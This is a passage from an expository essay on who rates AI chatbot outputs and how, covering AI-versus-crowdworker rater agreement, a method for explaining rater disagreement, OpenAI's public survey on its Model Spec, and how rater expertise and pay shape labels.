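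AI raters can be steadier than individual people. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well chatbots support people's control over their own lives, 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 replies, with about five people per reply. OpenAI's o3 model matched the average human score with an alpha of 0.583, compared with 0.320 for a typical crowdworker matched against the average of the others. But a rater whose scores vary less at random will match an average better than a less consistent individual does. The result is a good reason to use o3 in place of one crowdworker if the developer wants the average view, but it doesn't show that o3 can represent the people who disagreed with that average.

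Oesterling and colleagues also tried to find out why raters disagree, without asking them. They compiled a list of things a text might contain, such as ammunition, and had a model mark which of these each text contained. For each rater, they then fitted a few simple rules that predicted the rater's labels, for example that a reply is unsafe if two particular things occur together. Comparing two raters' rules suggests where their standards differ.

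As a check, the researchers told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method correctly identified the difference. It is less dependable for subtler differences between ordinary raters. On the drugs and weapons replies, the method's rules predicted 71 to 83 percent of the AI raters' labels, and their error rate of 17 to 29 percent was generally higher than the AI raters' rate of disagreement with each other.

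The causes that the study reports come from people, not from AI raters. Oesterling and colleagues applied the method to the 350 DICES conversations and looked for rules that individual raters followed but the safety experts did not. They found three patterns:

- Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had behaved badly, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply.
- Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts accepted this, but the policy didn't clearly cover it.
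- A further group objected to friendly follow-up questions about harmful topics, which the policy also left unclear.

Oesterling and colleagues call the first pattern a misunderstanding of the task. That may be right, since 19 of the 123 raters they analysed appear to be the ones that the DICES team had rejected for poor work. But a rater who thought a chatbot shouldn't chat pleasantly with someone abusive would produce the same labels. Rules fitted to labels show what a rater reacts to, but they can't be used to determine the rater's reasons.

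The study also compared groups of raters and found some differences that seem to reflect their values. In one conversation, the user argues that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responds warmly and steers the conversation to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to find this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The study notes that unclear wording and differences in values are hard to separate, since anyone who clarifies the policy has to decide which view to adopt. A company could use this method to find the passages of its constitution that AI raters interpret differently, but a person would still have to choose between the interpretations.

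### Asking the public about the Model Spec

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* compared the company's written standard with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US. These people judged examples, whereas participants in Collective Constitutional AI voted on principles. Each person ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where opinions differ, and explained the rankings. OpenAI had written three of the four replies to reflect different realistic opinions, so people were not choosing between near-copies.

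A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same replies by applying the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about what a chatbot should be willing to write, including political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure is less reassuring than it looks. If OpenAI counted pairs of replies, chance alone would give 50 percent. More importantly, GPT-5 had already learned from data about human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges, so its rankings might have matched most people's even without the Spec. OpenAI could have measured how much the Spec contributed by having the same model rank the replies without it.

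Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. Some clarified the Spec's wording where participants agreed with its intent but the text allowed other readings. Others would have changed a principle. The manual and automated methods often identified different issues. In one conversation, a researcher inferred that participants would value a response to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this preference.

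OpenAI adopted some proposals for the next version of the Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. Its reviewers considered risks that hadn't come up in the survey, such as whether a more permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation. That is a fair reason not to follow the rankings blindly, since people judging one reply at a time don't see the combined effect of a million replies. But OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognized their own views in them.

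In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence and had no authority. OpenAI is fairly open about this and lists legitimacy among the project's weaknesses. The survey did change the text, which is more influence than raters have in most labelling projects. But OpenAI still writes the Spec and sets its boundaries, according to Newsroom America's report on the October 2026 version.

### Who the human raters are now

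Companies still rely on people for some judgments but publish little about who makes them. In the cases they describe, professionals have become more prominent. In 2022, general contractors and crowdworkers judged harm for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has since used psychiatrists and psychologists to review ChatGPT's replies about mental health, and physicians for HealthBench.

One reason for the change is that crowdworkers can no longer reliably catch a good model's mistakes. *HumanAgencyBench* reviewed cases where o3 and the crowdworkers disagreed, and tended to side with o3. It suggests that the crowdworkers may have known too little about the subject or spent too little time on it. A doctor is clearly better at spotting a dangerous dose, but professionals are a narrower group. If companies replace the crowd with professionals for every kind of question, they will gain accuracy on the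 facts but lose some variety of opinion on everything else.

How raters are paid affects how carefully they work. If a rater earns 50 cents per comparison, spending five minutes reading both replies properly pays $6 an hour, while skimming them in two minutes pays $15. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage high-quality work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, than on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they paid per task. But Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and supplied about 80 percent of the data. They also pointed out that some newer models responded more slowly, which cut their earnings, and Anthropic raised their pay.

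Hurrying makes labels noisier, and James warns that it can also push raters towards the same superficial cues. None of these projects varied pay or deadlines to measure the effect. An easy test would be to give the same few hundred replies to two randomly chosen groups of raters, one paid by the hour and one by the task.

The Safe RLHF raters had comparatively good conditions. Dai and colleagues report estimated wages of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, at least about twice the local average, with eight-hour weekdays, free weekends and regular in-person meetings to relieve stress. Early discussions showed that crowdworkers might find it hard to judge helpfulness separately from harmlessness, so the researchers wrote two guides with explanations and examples. The labelling firm's quality team handled later questions and discussed them with the researchers, sometimes daily.

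Without such help, raters have to guess what the rules mean, and they have good reason to choose the interpretation they think their employer wants. Ouyang and colleagues list being paid for the work among the influences on their contractors' preferences. A firm that risks having its batches rejected will steer its raters towards the researchers' answers. That serves the purpose of prescriptive labelling, but in a project meant to collect people's own views, the same pressure would remove dissent without anyone noticing. If Carla needed the money and her labels kept coming back as errors, she would probably stop objecting to replies that don't disclose an AI, and the developer would record higher agreement.
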